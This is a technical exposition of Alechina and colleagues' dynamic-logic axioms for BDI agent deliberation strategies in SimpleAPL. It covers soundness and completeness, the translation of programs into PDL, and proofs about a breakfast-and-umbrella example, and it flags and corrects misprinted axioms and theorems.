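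The paper prints A18 without "startᵢ ∨", but the matching condition on models includes it. Without that disjunct, one could not prove that an agent never adopts a plan it already has under way.

These axioms differ from the loop in one way. When a plan ends, eᵢ makes stepᵢ false, which may erase the only record that the agent has just executed a step. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is in room 1 with a charged battery. It adopts the plan for room 2 and tests for room 2, then adopts the plan for room 1, tests for room 1 and sucks. Room 1 is now clean, the plan for room 1 is complete, and the battery is flat.

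Under the loop, the robot must apply the recharging rule next. In the logic, it can do so before e₁. But after e₁ every step flag is false, so under A18 it cannot apply any rule until it has executed a step of the plan for room 2. The axioms therefore allow a run that the loop excludes. This discrepancy would disappear if eᵢ left stepᵢ unchanged, since the flag becomes false anyway when the agent next applies a rule. The breakfast program is too small for the problem to arise.

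### One step of every plan, then a rule

Under (am), each plan advances once per round, so the agent must track which plans have had their turn. Let *stepped* (p in the paper) mean that every plan under way has executed a step in this round or has failed. Let onlyᵢ mean that stepᵢ is true and every other step flag is false.

```
A19  precⱼ(α) ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ ¬stepᵢ ∧ φ
       → ⟨[αᵢ]⟩(stepᵢ ∧ postⱼ(α) ∧ φ)
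A20  precⱼ(α) ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ stepᵢ ∧ stepped ∧ norules ∧ φ
       → ⟨[αᵢ]⟩(onlyᵢ ∧ postⱼ(α) ∧ φ)
A21  ψ ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ ¬stepᵢ ∧ φ
       → ⟨[tᵢ(ψ)]⟩(stepᵢ ∧ φ)
A22  ψ ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ stepᵢ ∧ stepped ∧ norules ∧ φ
       → ⟨[tᵢ(ψ)]⟩(onlyᵢ ∧ φ)
A23  noprec(α) ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ ¬stepᵢ ∧ φ
       → ⟨[αᵢ]⟩(failᵢ ∧ stepᵢ ∧ φ)
A24  noprec(α) ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ stepᵢ ∧ stepped ∧ norules ∧ φ
       → ⟨[αᵢ]⟩(failᵢ ∧ onlyᵢ ∧ φ)
A25  stepᵢ ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ ¬(stepped ∧ norules) → [uᵢ]⊥
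A26  ¬startᵢ ∧ condᵢ ∧ stepped ∧ φ
       → ⟨[δrᵢ]⟩(startᵢ ∧ exec ∧ φ)
A27  startᵢ ∨ ¬condᵢ ∨ ¬stepped → [δrᵢ]⊥
```

The axioms for steps come in pairs. A19, A21 and A23 apply when plan i has not yet had its turn in this round. A20, A22 and A24 apply when every plan has had its turn and no rule is applicable. A new round then begins without applying a rule, and the first plan to move sets the other plans' step flags to false. A25 prevents a plan from taking a second turn in any other situation.

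The paper prints A27 with ¬startᵢ where it should have startᵢ. In the initial state of the breakfast program no plan is under way, so the printed A27 would prevent the agent from applying r1, although A26 guarantees that it can.

The paper also omits stepᵢ from the conditions of A22 and A24, although A20 includes it. Once the agent has achieved both goals, all flags are false, no rule is applicable, and the agent still believes it is raining. In that state, A21 would make step₁ true after t₁(raining), but the printed A22, with ¬step₁ as part of φ, would make it false. The agent does not execute that test again, but the axioms cover every state, so they would be inconsistent with the run the paper uses them to prove.

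### The four strategies on the running program

In all four strategies, the agent can apply rᵢ only if condᵢ holds. The strategies differ in what else they require.

| Strategy | Axioms | Further condition for applying rᵢ | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | A9, A10 | ¬startᵢ | plan i is not under way |
| (ni) | A11, A12 | ¬startⱼ for every j | no plan is under way |
| (as) | A17, A18 | ¬startᵢ ∧ (¬exec ∨ noplans) | plan i is not under way, and the agent has executed a step since it last applied a rule or has no plan that can continue |
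| (am) | A26, A27 | ¬startᵢ ∧ stepped | plan i is not under way, and every plan under way has had its turn or failed |

Suppose that the agent follows (am), has applied r1, and has just found that it is raining. The following formulas are true:

```
start₁ ∧ step₁ ∧ ¬fail₁ ∧ ¬start₂ ∧ ¬step₂ ∧ ¬fail₂
Bhome ∧ Braining ∧ Gbreakfast ∧ Gwork
```

From the axioms, one can prove that the agent may apply the breakfast rule, r2:

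1. The only plan under way is plan 1, and step₁ is true, so *stepped* holds.
2. cond₂ is Gbreakfast ∧ Bhome, which holds, and start₂ is false.
3. Let φ be start₁ ∧ Bhome ∧ Braining ∧ Gbreakfast ∧ Gwork. By A26, ⟨[δr₂]⟩(start₂ ∧ exec ∧ φ).

One can also prove that the agent may not take its umbrella yet:

1. Rule r2 is applicable, so *norules* is false, and so is *stepped* ∧ *norules*.
2. step₁ is true and fail₁ is false.
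3. By A25, [take_umbrella₁]⊥.

The other strategies treat the same point in the run differently. (Under (i) and (ni), step₁ is still false, because their axioms never set it.)

| Strategy | May the agent apply r2? | May it take the umbrella? |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | yes, by A9 | yes, by A6 |
| (ni) | no, by A12 | yes, by A6 |
| (as) | yes, by A17 | no, by A16 |
| (am) | yes, by A26 | no, by A25 |

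(as) and (am) first differ after the agent has applied r2 and taken the umbrella. The next step of the work plan is then to leave home. Under (as), *norules* holds because both rules have their plans under way, so A13 permits walk_work₁ and the agent may miss breakfast. Under (am), plan 2 has not had its turn, so *stepped* is false and A25 gives [walk_work₁]⊥, which means the agent has to eat before leaving.

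### Soundness and completeness

Each strategy has its own class of models, and Theorems 1 to 4 of the paper state that the axioms for (i), (ni), (as) and (am) are sound and weakly complete for the corresponding class. Alechina and colleagues define the classes by conditions C1 to C22, which restate the axioms as constraints on the arrows between states. For example, C8 matches A9 and A10 and requires that an arrow for δrᵢ lead from s to s′ if and only if startᵢ is false and condᵢ is true in s, and s′ differs from s only in that startᵢ is true.

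Some of the 2011 conditions do not specify whether a suitable s′ exists, or whether an action may run in cases they do not cover. The theorems require the reading made explicit in the 2008 paper, in which an action has a transition wherever its stated preconditions hold and nowhere else.

Soundness is easier to prove than completeness, since each axiom restates a condition on the models, but it depends on which formulas φ may stand for. An action's frame condition must leave out whatever the action changes, so φ in A4 must not contain stepᵢ, although the paper excludes only startᵢ and failᵢ. Except in A3 and A7, where the agent's state stays the same, φ must also contain no box or diamond formulas. Otherwise φ in A9 could be ⟨δrᵢ⟩⊤, which means that the agent can apply rᵢ. A9 would then imply that the agent can apply rᵢ again immediately afterwards, which A10 forbids. So φ should come from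 the part of the language without such formulas, which Alechina and colleagues call L₀ in the chapter on theorem proving.

To prove weak completeness, it is enough to show that every consistent formula, meaning one whose negation cannot be derived from the axioms, is true in some state of some model in the class. If a formula were true in every state of every model in the class but not derivable, its negation would be consistent and therefore true in some state, which is a contradiction.

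The proof builds a model for a given consistent formula θ out of formulas:

1. Collect a finite set of relevant formulas, the closure of θ. It contains the parts of θ, their negations, and the results of taking programs apart. If it contains ⟨ρ₁;ρ₂⟩χ, for example, it also contains ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩χ. To these the proof adds the flags and the formulas for tests, preconditions and postconditions.
2. Let each state be a maximal consistent subset of the closure, that is, a consistent set to which one cannot add another formula from the closure without contradiction. If the closure has n formulas, there are at most 2ⁿ such states.
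3. Draw an arrow for the atomic program a from state A to state B if "everything in A is true, and a can lead to a state where everything in B is true" is consistent.
4. Read the beliefs, goals and flags of each state from its formulas. One can then show that a formula in the closure is true in a state exactly if it belongs to that state.
5. Since θ is consistent, it belongs to at least one state, and is true there.

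Steps 1 to 5 follow the standard proof for PDL. The closure is named after Fischer and Ladner, who proved in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs* (1979) that a nondeterministic algorithm can decide in exponential time whether a PDL formula is satisfiable.

Only the final check, that the model meets the strategy's conditions, is specific to agents. For C8, suppose a state contains ¬startᵢ and the goal and belief conditions of rᵢ. The diamond half of A9 guarantees an arrow to some state, and the box half guarantees that startᵢ is true there and everything else is unchanged. A10 excludes such an arrow from any other state. The remaining conditions match their axioms in the same way.

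The published proof has two gaps, both easy to repair. Its closure omits the rules' goal and belief conditions, which the check of C8 relies on. One can add Bp, Gp and G−p for every atom p in the program, since there are finitely many atoms.

The other gap concerns goals. In A6, the paper does not allow φ to contain any variable from the action's postcondition. The postcondition of `walk_work` mentions `home`, so φ cannot include ¬Ghome. As a result, one cannot prove that walking to work does not give an agent the goal of being at home, although this is true in every model. Letting φ contain goals that the action does not achieve fixes this, and A13, A19 and A20 need the same change.

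Alechina and colleagues write out the proof only for (i) and describe the proofs for the other strategies as similar. That is plausible, because the same kind of matching works for them. But the contradictions in A22, A24 and A27 are in the system for (am), so Theorem 4 can hold only for the corrected axioms.

### Adding another strategy

According to Alechina and colleagues, the method works for any strategy with distinct phases that each allow particular operations. To add a strategy, one must choose flags that identify the phases and write axioms for what the agent can do in each phase and how the flags change. Each permission needs a matching prohibition, as A9 needs A10. One must then check the completeness proof and the correspondence with the operational semantics against the new conditions.

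Some strategies need no new flags. Suppose the agent should follow (ni) but prefer breakfast to work whenever both rules are applicable. It is enough to change the axioms for r1:

```
A11′  ¬start₁ ∧ ¬start₂ ∧ cond₁ ∧ ¬cond₂ ∧ φ → ⟨[δr₁]⟩(start₁ ∧ φ)
A12′  start₁ ∨ start₂ ∨ ¬cond₁ ∨ cond₂ → [δr₁]⊥
```

In the initial state cond₂ holds, so the agent must apply r2 and eat. It then no longer has the goal `breakfast`, cond₂ becomes false, and the agent can apply r1. With this priority, the agent achieves both goals without interleaving plans. The 2011 paper leaves for future work both strategies that prioritize particular goals and additional phases for events and sensing.

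A strategy that executes two steps of each plan per round would need more flags, because stepᵢ has the same value after one step as after two. In the 2008 paper, Alechina and colleagues suggest adding control variables for such strategies.

Fairness is harder to express. A fair `choose_plan` would never pass over a plan forever, so a plan with an endless loop could not keep the others waiting forever under (as). No finite sequence of steps violates this requirement, because the agent could always choose the waiting plan next. Axioms that permit or forbid single steps therefore cannot enforce it, but they can enforce a stricter rule, such as the turn-taking in (am), under which no plan waits longer than one round.

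## Translating a program into a formula and proving a property

The axioms for a strategy describe single steps, but "the agent ends up fed and at work" is a claim about whole runs. Proving it also requires a PDL expression for everything the agent may do, from applying its first rule to ending its last plan. In the 2011 paper, Alechina and colleagues construct this expression, the program translation ξ(Λ), and prove that its paths correspond to the agent's runs in the operational semantics.

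### Translating the plans

A function f translates the plan of rule rᵢ piece by piece:

| Plan | Translation |
|---|---|
| action α | αᵢ |
| π1; π2 | f(π1); f(π2) |
| `if φ then π1 else π2` | (tᵢ(φ); f(π1)) ∪ (tᵢ(¬φ); f(π2)) |
| `while φ do π` | (tᵢ(φ); f(π))*; tᵢ(¬φ) |

The last two lines are PDL's usual abbreviations for `if` and `while`, with the atomic tests tᵢ in place of ordinary tests. To translate a whole rule, one puts δrᵢ in front of its plan and eᵢ behind it. With shorter names for the actions, the two rules of the breakfast program become:

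```
Work      = δr₁; ((t₁(raining); umb₁) ∪ (t₁(¬raining); sun₁)); walk₁; e₁
Breakfast = δr₂; eat₂; e₂
```

Work contains both branches of the `if`, whatever the weather. The axioms determine which branch can run.

The remaining step is to combine the translated rules into one expression. Alechina and colleagues have done this in two ways, which differ in where the deliberation strategy appears.

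### A separate expression for each strategy

In their 2007 paper, Alechina and colleagues wrote the strategy into the expression itself. The chapter on theorem proving is an extended version of that paper, and in it Alechina and colleagues give one expression for non-interleaved and one for interleaved execution. Writing ρ⁺ for one or more repetitions of ρ, they are:

```
non-interleaved:   ( ⋃ over rᵢ in Λ of  condᵢ?; f(πᵢ) )⁺

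interleaved:       ⋃ over non-empty Λ′ ⊆ Λ of
                     ( ∥ over rᵢ in Λ′ of  (condᵢ?; f(πᵢ))⁺ )
```

A state in this version consists of beliefs and goals, with no control flags. Applying a rule is therefore a test of its goal and belief conditions, which leaves the state unchanged, and actions have no plan index.

Under the first expression, the agent picks a rule whose conditions hold, executes its plan to the end, and repeats. Under the second, it picks a set of rules, uses each at least once, and mixes the steps of different rules in any order. For the breakfast program, let W be the test of cond₁ followed by the work plan, and E the test of cond₂ followed by the breakfast plan. The expressions are then (W ∪ E)⁺ and W⁺ ∪ E⁺ ∪ (W⁺ ∥ E⁺).

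An expression for (am) would be much harder to write in this style. Without flags in the state, the expression would have to track how far each plan has run and whether it has had its turn. This is possible because a plan has only finitely many positions, but the expression would need a separate piece for every combination of positions, and the programmer would have to write a new expression for every program.

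### One expression for all strategies

In 2008, Alechina and colleagues replaced the two expressions with one and moved the strategy into the axioms. The 2011 version is:

```
ξ(Λ) = ⋃ over non-empty Λ′ ⊆ Λ of
         ( ∥ over rᵢ in Λ′ of  (δrᵢ; f(πᵢ); eᵢ)⁺ )
```

For the breakfast program this gives:

ξ(Λ) = Work⁺ ∪ Breakfast⁺ ∪ (Work⁺ ∥ Breakfast⁺)

This expression has the same shape as the older interleaved one, but the rule's conditions are now in the axioms for δrᵢ instead of the expression itself. The expression covers every order of steps that strategy (i) permits. The axioms for the other strategies exclude some of these orders.

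Under (ni), for example, A12 prevents any path from mixing the two plans, so ξ(Λ) has the same legal paths as the older non-interleaved expression, (Work ∪ Breakfast)⁺. Alechina and colleagues point out this kind of equivalence in the 2008 paper. The axioms now exclude interleaving, which the structure of the expression did before.

The main advantage is that a property has the same formula under every strategy. If one can prove the formula from the axioms for (am) and refute it from those for (as), the difference must come from the strategy, because nothing else has changed. The disadvantage is that each strategy needs its own completeness theorem. In the older design, one theorem covered both strategies because the axioms described only actions.

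The 2008 version put the repetition outside the interleaving, as (⋃ ∥ (δrᵢ; f(πᵢ); eᵢ))*. In each round, a rule can occur only once, and all plans must end before the next round. The expression therefore leaves out runs in which a robot recharges twice during one long plan. The 2011 paper includes these runs by moving the repetition inside the interleaving.

Alechina and colleagues describe the size of ξ(Λ) as linear in the size of the program. This is true if ξ(Λ) is written as an interleaving of (δrᵢ; f(πᵢ); eᵢ)* for all the rules, but not if it is written as a union over sets of rules, which has 2ⁿ − 1 parts for n rules, or 1,023 for ten. The interleaved form describes the same paths as the union, plus the empty path, in which the agent does nothing.

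### Matching paths to runs

A proof about ξ(Λ) applies to the agent only if the paths of ξ(Λ) correspond to the agent's runs. Theorems 5 to 8 address this for (i), (ni), (as) and (am), in that order. In each theorem, the agent starts in configuration c₀, and the model's initial state s₀ matches c₀. By each theorem, the agent can reach a configuration c if and only if ξ(Λ) describes a path from s₀ to a state that matches c.

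For (i), a state matches a configuration under three conditions:

- They have the same beliefs and goals.
- startᵢ is true exactly if the plan base contains a plan from rᵢ.
- No failᵢ is true, because the agent drops a failed plan at once and so is never in a configuration with one.

One direction of the proof turns runs into paths. Each transition of the agent has a counterpart in the model:

| Transition | Steps in the model |
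|---|---|
| apply rule rᵢ | δrᵢ |
| execute action α of plan i | αᵢ |
| evaluate a condition ψ in plan i | tᵢ(ψ) or tᵢ(¬ψ) |
| fail to execute α and drop plan i | αᵢ, then the rest of the plan without effect, then eᵢ |

If a successful action or a test completes the plan, eᵢ follows it.

For the other direction, Alechina and colleagues imagine two markers, one on s₀ in the model and one on c₀ in the operational semantics. The first marker moves along a path of ξ(Λ), sometimes several steps at a time. After each move, the second marker must move by one transition to a matching configuration. If this is always possible, the agent has a run that corresponds to the path.

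Suppose the first marker's next step is walk₁. Since ξ(Λ) describes the path, δr₁ and the earlier steps of the work plan must have come before it. The second marker has matched those steps, so the plan base now contains `r1 : walk_work`. The markers are at matching positions, so the agent believes `home` in the configuration if and only if Bhome is true in the state. The second marker can therefore match walk₁ with a successful or a failed action, as required.

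The markers move as follows along a path on which an agent using (as) misses breakfast:

| First marker | Second marker | Plan base afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| δr₁ | apply r1 | r1 : if raining …; walk_work |
| t₁(raining) | test for rain | r1 : take_umbrella; walk_work |
| δr₂ | apply r2 | r1 : take_umbrella; walk_work, r2 : eat_breakfast |
| umb₁ | take the umbrella | r1 : walk_work, r2 : eat_breakfast |
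| walk₁, e₁ | walk to work | r2 : eat_breakfast |
| eat₂, e₂ | fail to eat and drop the plan | empty |

The plan indices simplify this argument because α₁ and α₂ are separate atomic programs, which makes it clear which plan a step belongs to. In the chapter, actions have no index, so two plans may both begin with α and a step labelled α could belong to either. Identifying the plan then requires looking further along the path to see which plan's next action follows.

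### Only configurations without plans

As printed, Theorems 5 to 8 apply to every configuration c, but they can hold only if c has an empty plan base and the agent has taken at least one step. ξ(Λ) runs every plan it starts to its end, eᵢ, so all start flags are false at the end of every path. Just after applying r1, for example, the agent has one plan under way, and no path of ξ(Λ) ends in a matching state. The lemma behind Theorem 5 does restrict both ends of the path to empty plan bases, as do the corresponding theorems in the 2008 paper and the chapter.

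The effect of this restriction depends on how the language treats failure. In most of the runs under (i) where the agent misses breakfast, it leaves home with an unexecuted breakfast plan. In the 2011 version of SimpleAPL, the agent later drops that plan, so its plan base becomes empty and a box formula covers the run. In the chapter's version, the plan stays in the plan base, and a box formula would cover only the run in which the agent never adopts the plan.

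The theorems for (as) and (am) need further repairs. Their definition of matching also relates the step flags to the configuration, but it counts only belief updates as steps. It should count tests too, since A14 and A21 make step₁ true after the test for rain.

The timing of eᵢ also matters, because ξ(Λ) allows other plans to take steps between the last action of plan i and eᵢ. This is harmless under (i), where no other plan depends on the flags of plan i, and under (ni), where there is no other plan. But under (as) and (am), the delay can hide an applicable rule. While startᵢ is still true, *norules* may hold and let another plan continue. In the operational semantics, however, plan i is gone, rᵢ is applicable again, and the agent has to apply it, so the second marker has no matching move.

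To restore the match, one can require that once a plan has finished or failed, it reaches its eᵢ before anything else happens. Under (as), eᵢ must also leave stepᵢ unchanged, for the reason given with its axioms. The breakfast program avoids both problems because neither of its rules applies again once its plan has ended.

### Why (am) puts breakfast before the walk

Let φ₀ describe the initial state: all flags are false, and Bhome, Braining, Gbreakfast and Gwork are true. Alechina and colleagues state that the following formula is derivable from the axioms for (am), so that the agent is guaranteed to achieve both goals:

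φ₀ → ⟨[ξ(Λ)]⟩(Bbreakfast ∧ Bwork)

By the PDL axiom for choice, the box half splits into separate claims about Work⁺, Breakfast⁺ and Work⁺ ∥ Breakfast⁺.

Take Work⁺ first, in which the agent never applies the breakfast rule. Let χ be ¬start₂ ∧ ¬fail₁ ∧ Bhome ∧ Braining ∧ Gbreakfast ∧ Gwork. Four instances of the axioms are enough:

```
φ₀                   → ⟨[δr₁]⟩(start₁ ∧ ¬step₁ ∧ χ)            A26
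start₁ ∧ ¬step₁ ∧ χ  → ⟨[t₁(raining)]⟩(start₁ ∧ step₁ ∧ χ)     A21
start₁ ∧ ¬step₁ ∧ χ  → [t₁(¬raining)]⊥                         A5
start₁ ∧ step₁ ∧ χ   → [umb₁]⊥                                 A25
```

The paper lists these instances but omits ¬fail₁, which the last three need. The last line holds because r2 is still applicable. Together the four lines imply φ₀ → [Work⁺]⊥, which means Work⁺ has no finished run. Under (am), the agent cannot get to work without adopting the breakfast plan.

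The paper stops there, but the rest of the derivation is not much longer. Consider Work⁺ ∥ Breakfast⁺. Every run of two interleaved programs begins with a step of one or the other, so one can go through the possible next steps and check each against the axioms. If the agent applies r1 first and takes its umbrella before eating, the result is:

| Last step | Flags now true | Possible next steps | Permitted | Blocked |
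|---|---|---|---|---|
| δr₁ | start₁ | t₁(raining), t₁(¬raining), δr₂ | t₁(raining), by A21 | t₁(¬raining), by A5; δr₂, by A27 |
| t₁(raining) | start₁, step₁ | umb₁, δr₂ | δr₂, by A26 | umb₁, by A25 |
| δr₂ | start₁, start₂ | umb₁, eat₂ | both, by A19 | none |
| umb₁ | start₁, step₁, start₂ | walk₁, eat₂ | eat₂, by A19 | walk₁, by A25 |
| eat₂ | start₁, step₁, start₂, step₂ | walk₁, e₂ | walk₁, by A20; e₂, by A4 | none |

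In the fourth row, the agent must eat breakfast before it walks. Plan 2 has not yet had its turn, so A25 gives [walk₁]⊥, and hence [walk₁;ρ]A for every program ρ and formula A. The proof therefore only needs to cover the paths that continue with eat₂. Let φ be start₁ ∧ step₁ ∧ start₂ ∧ Bhome ∧ Gwork. Since the agent believes `home`, and step₂ and fail₂ are false, A19 gives ⟨[eat₂]⟩(step₂ ∧ Bbreakfast ∧ φ).

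If the agent eats before taking its umbrella, it also eats before walking, because umb₁ precedes walk₁ in Work. The same is true if it applies r2 first, because A27 blocks δr₁ until the agent has eaten.

So on every path, Bbreakfast is true before walk₁. No action of the program removes `breakfast` from the beliefs, so by the frame conditions Bbreakfast stays true until the end. The walk succeeds, because only `walk_work` removes `home`, and it makes Bwork true. By A1, the agent then has neither goal, and by A27 it can apply neither rule. It therefore cannot begin a second round of Work⁺ or Breakfast⁺, so the proof needs no induction on the repetitions.

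### A run that stops too soon

This leaves Breakfast⁺, and here the printed formula fails. From the initial state, A26 permits δr₂, A19 permits eat₂ and A4 permits e₂:

φ₀ → ⟨δr₂; eat₂; e₂⟩(Bbreakfast ∧ Gwork ∧ Bhome)

By A1, Gwork implies ¬Bwork. So ξ(Λ) describes a run that ends with the agent fed but still at home, and the axioms for (am) refute the box formula that the paper presents as derivable. The problem is in ξ(Λ), because its runs end whenever all the plans in them have ended, even if the agent still has a rule to apply. An agent using (am) would go on to apply r1 and walk to work.

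The same short run is possible under (i), (ni) and (as), so the printed box formula is false under all four strategies and cannot distinguish between them.

The remedy, which is not in the paper, is to require the goals only where no rule is applicable:

φ₀ → [ξ(Λ)](norules → Bbreakfast ∧ Bwork)

At the end of a run of ξ(Λ) all start flags are false, so *norules* means that no rule has both its goal and belief conditions satisfied. After δr₂; eat₂; e₂, the agent wants to be at work and believes it is at home, so r₁ is applicable and the formula places no requirement on this run. All finished runs of Work⁺ ∥ Breakfast⁺ end with both goals achieved, and Work⁺ has no finished runs. The corrected formula is therefore derivable for (am).

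A separate diamond formula should state that a successful final run exists:

φ₀ → ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩(norules ∧ Bbreakfast ∧ Bwork)

It would not be enough to write ⟨[ξ(Λ)]⟩(norules → Bbreakfast ∧ Bwork), because the run that stops after breakfast already satisfies the diamond half.

ξ(Λ) also needs a small change to handle an agent that starts away from home with the same two goals. Neither rule is applicable, so ξ(Λ) has no run, which makes even the corrected box formula true. The linear form of ξ(Λ) avoids this problem because its empty path ends in the initial state, where *norules* is true and the goals are not achieved.

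In the chapter, Alechina and colleagues get around early stopping by fixing the number of rounds. Let *vac* be one round of the vacuum cleaner under non-interleaved execution, in which the robot applies one rule and finishes its plan. If the robot starts in room 1 with a charged battery and both rooms to clean, they prove:

[vac³](Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2)

The robot needs exactly three rounds to clean one room, recharge and clean the other. The formula would be false with vac⁺, since the robot has cleaned only one room after the first round.

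Counting rounds can be misleading if some runs are shorter than others. Under (ni), the breakfast agent needs two rounds if it eats first, but it can complete only one if it goes to work first. A box formula about exactly two rounds would be true even though the agent can miss breakfast, because the formula doesn't cover the one-round run. The condition *norules* applies to final runs of any length.

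### The runs that miss breakfast

Showing that the corrected formula fails under each of the other strategies requires a path of that strategy's ξ(Λ) that ends with *norules* true and Bbreakfast false.

| Strategy | Path | Axioms that permit each step |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | δr₁; t₁(raining); umb₁; walk₁; e₁ | A9, A7, A6, A6, A4 |
| (ni) | δr₁; t₁(raining); umb₁; walk₁; e₁ | A11, A7, A6, A6, A4 |
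| (as) | δr₁; t₁(raining); δr₂; umb₁; walk₁; e₁; eat₂; e₂ | A17, A14, A17, A13, A13, A4, A15, A4 |

On each path, the agent ends up at work and still has the goal `breakfast`. Since r2 requires `home`, neither rule is applicable.

Alechina and colleagues give the same path for (i) and (ni), and observe that r2 can no longer apply at its end. The corrected formula requires this condition, but the printed one omits it.

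Their path for (as) mistakenly begins δr₁; t₁(raining); umb₁; δr₂, so that the agent takes its umbrella before applying r2. After the test for rain, step₁ is true and r2 is applicable, so A16 blocks umb₁. The table uses the order that the same paper gives earlier, where it introduces the strategies.

The four strategies compare as follows in the initial state of the breakfast program:

| Formula | (i) | (ni) | (as) | (am) |
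|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ξ(Λ)](Bbreakfast ∧ Bwork) | false | false | false | false |
| ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩(Bbreakfast ∧ Bwork) | true | true | true | true |
| [ξ(Λ)](norules → Bwork) | true | true | true | true |
| [ξ(Λ)](norules → Bbreakfast ∧ Bwork) | false | false | false | true |

The second row is true throughout because every strategy allows the agent to eat first, end that plan, and then go to work. Only the last row separates (am) from the other strategies, even though every column uses the same program and the same ξ(Λ).

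## What the proved formulas guarantee

A formula about ξ(Λ) describes the agent's beliefs and goals when it has finished or dropped every plan it adopted. It doesn't cover what happens while a plan is under way, runs that never finish, or anything in the world that the agent is wrong about. PDL can cover some of these cases, but others need a different logic.

### The ends of finished runs

A box formula covers only the ends of finished runs, so a harmful state in mid-plan can escape it. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is in room 1 with a charged battery, has the goal `clean1`, and has only this rule:

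```
clean1 <- battery | suck; charge
```

Sucking flattens the battery and charging restores it. The only finished run executes both actions, so this formula is derivable under all four strategies:

φ₀ → ⟨[ξ(Λ)]⟩(Bclean1 ∧ Bbattery)

Yet the battery is flat between the two actions. A developer who needs the robot to have power at all times could easily misread the formula as a proof that it does.

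ξ(Λ) can stop while a rule still applies. This complicated the proof about breakfast, but it helps with safety properties because [ξ(Λ)]ψ then covers every later moment at which the plan base is empty. Under (ni), those moments include the gap between any two plans, so the formula is informative even about a robot that cleans and recharges forever. An agent that interleaves its plans may always adopt the next plan before it finishes the last. In that case its plan base is never empty again, and the formula covers no part of its run.

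A diamond formula, which is true if at least one run succeeds, is most useful to a developer who controls the choices the strategy leaves open. It shows that some way of making those choices succeeds, and the developer can then look for it, for example by giving the breakfast rule priority. If the choices are random, the formula gives little assurance.

A stricter strategy only removes runs, so a box formula about beliefs and goals that holds under (i) also holds under the other three strategies. A diamond formula, however, may become false under a stricter strategy. For example, ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩(norules ∧ Gbreakfast) is true under (ni), but giving breakfast priority removes the only run that makes it true.

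### An agent that waits forever

Even ⟨[ξ(Λ)]⟩ψ, which combines the box and the diamond, can be true of an agent that never achieves ψ. To see this, keep the breakfast rule r2, drop the work rule, and add a rule that makes the agent wait for as long as it is at home:

```
BeliefUpdates:
  {home} eat_breakfast {breakfast}
  {home} wait          {}

Beliefs:
  home

Goals:
  breakfast

PG rules:
  r2: breakfast <- home | eat_breakfast
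  r3: <- home | while home do {wait}
```

The translation of r3 is:

Loop = δr₃; (t₃(home); wait₃)*; t₃(¬home); e₃

No action takes the agent out of the house, so `wait` never fails and fail₃ stays false. By A5, t₃(¬home) cannot run. Loop therefore has no finished run, either alone or interleaved with the breakfast plan. The only finished run of ξ(Λ) is δr₂; eat₂; e₂, which ends with the agent fed, so this formula is derivable under all four strategies:

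φ₀ → ⟨[ξ(Λ)]⟩Bbreakfast

Suppose an agent using (ni) applies r3 first. This makes start₃ true, and it stays true because only e₃ can make it false. By A12, the agent cannot apply r2 while start₃ is true. It tests whether it is at home, waits, and tests again forever, without eating. The proved formula is correct, but it does not cover this run.

The condition *norules* gives only partial protection. In this program, r3 is applicable at the end of every finished run, so ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩(norules ∧ Bbreakfast) is false, which should alert the developer that the agent never comes to rest. But if r3 also required the goal `breakfast`, neither rule would apply after the agent had eaten. The box and diamond formulas with *norules* would then both be true, even though the agent could still wait forever.

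A box formula doesn't cover unfinished runs, including those in which the agent loops endlessly and those in which a false test blocks it for good, as in the version of SimpleAPL in the chapter on theorem proving.

### When fairness helps

Here, a run is fair if the agent eventually takes every option that stays open from some point on. This is weak fairness; strong fairness also covers options that keep opening and closing. Verifiers often assume fairness to exclude runs in which a scheduler ignores one task forever. Whether this assumption is enough to guarantee breakfast depends on the deliberation strategy.

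| Strategy | ⟨[ξ(Λ)]⟩Bbreakfast | Agent eats on every run | Agent eats on every fair run |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | true | no | yes |
| (ni) | true | no | no |
| (as) | true | no | yes |
| (am) | true | yes | yes |

Under (i), the agent can apply r2 at any point during the loop, so a run in which it never does is unfair. Under (as), it has to apply r2 in the second round, but `choose_plan` may then keep selecting the waiting plan. This is also unfair, because the agent could eat at any time. Under (am), the agent eats in the second round at the latest, because every plan gets a turn.

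Fairness does not help under (ni). The agent chooses between r2 and r3 once, and r2 is blocked after that, so the agent is not passing over an available option. Even strong fairness makes no difference, because r2 never becomes available again. The developer has to change the program or the strategy, for instance by giving r2 priority.

PDL cannot in general express the properties in the last two columns of the table, because its formulas quantify only over finite paths, which exclude endless runs.

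### Checking the states inside a run

The simplest way to catch a harmful state in mid-plan is to record it. For example, adding an atom `wasflat` to the postconditions of `suck` records that the vacuum cleaner's battery has been flat. If no other action removes the atom and no rule or condition refers to it, the vacuum cleaner behaves as before, and the formula [ξ(Λ)]¬Bwasflat is correctly false. This needs no new axioms, but each property needs its own record. The formula also still covers only finished runs, so a vacuum cleaner that flattened its battery and then entered an endless loop would pass the check.

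A more general solution is to describe the initial segments of runs. Let pre(ρ) be a program whose paths are all the initial segments of the paths of ρ, including those that stop in mid-plan. One can construct it piece by piece, where *skip* is a program that does nothing:

| Program | Its initial segments |
|---|---|
| atomic program a | skip ∪ a |
| α;β | pre(α) ∪ (α;pre(β)) |
| α∪β | pre(α) ∪ pre(β) |
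| α* | α*;pre(α) |
| α ∥ β | pre(α) ∥ pre(β) |

The formula [pre(ξ(Λ))]ψ means that ψ holds at every moment of every run. This includes endless runs, because each moment of an endless run comes after finitely many steps. For the waiting agent, [pre(ξ(Λ))]Bhome is true, so the agent never leaves home, however long it waits. For the vacuum cleaner, [pre(ξ(Λ))]Bbattery is false because the segment δr; suck ends with a flat battery.

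Proving [U*]ψ, where U is the union of all atomic programs, would not work as a way to verify safety. The models also allow steps that are not next in any of the agent's plans, so [U*]ψ could be false for a safe agent.

The proof must also match mid-plan states to configurations with plans under way. The correspondence theorems do not do this, since they are restricted to empty plan bases. For (i), the first lemma behind those theorems fills most of this gap, because it turns a run between any two configurations into a path in the model.

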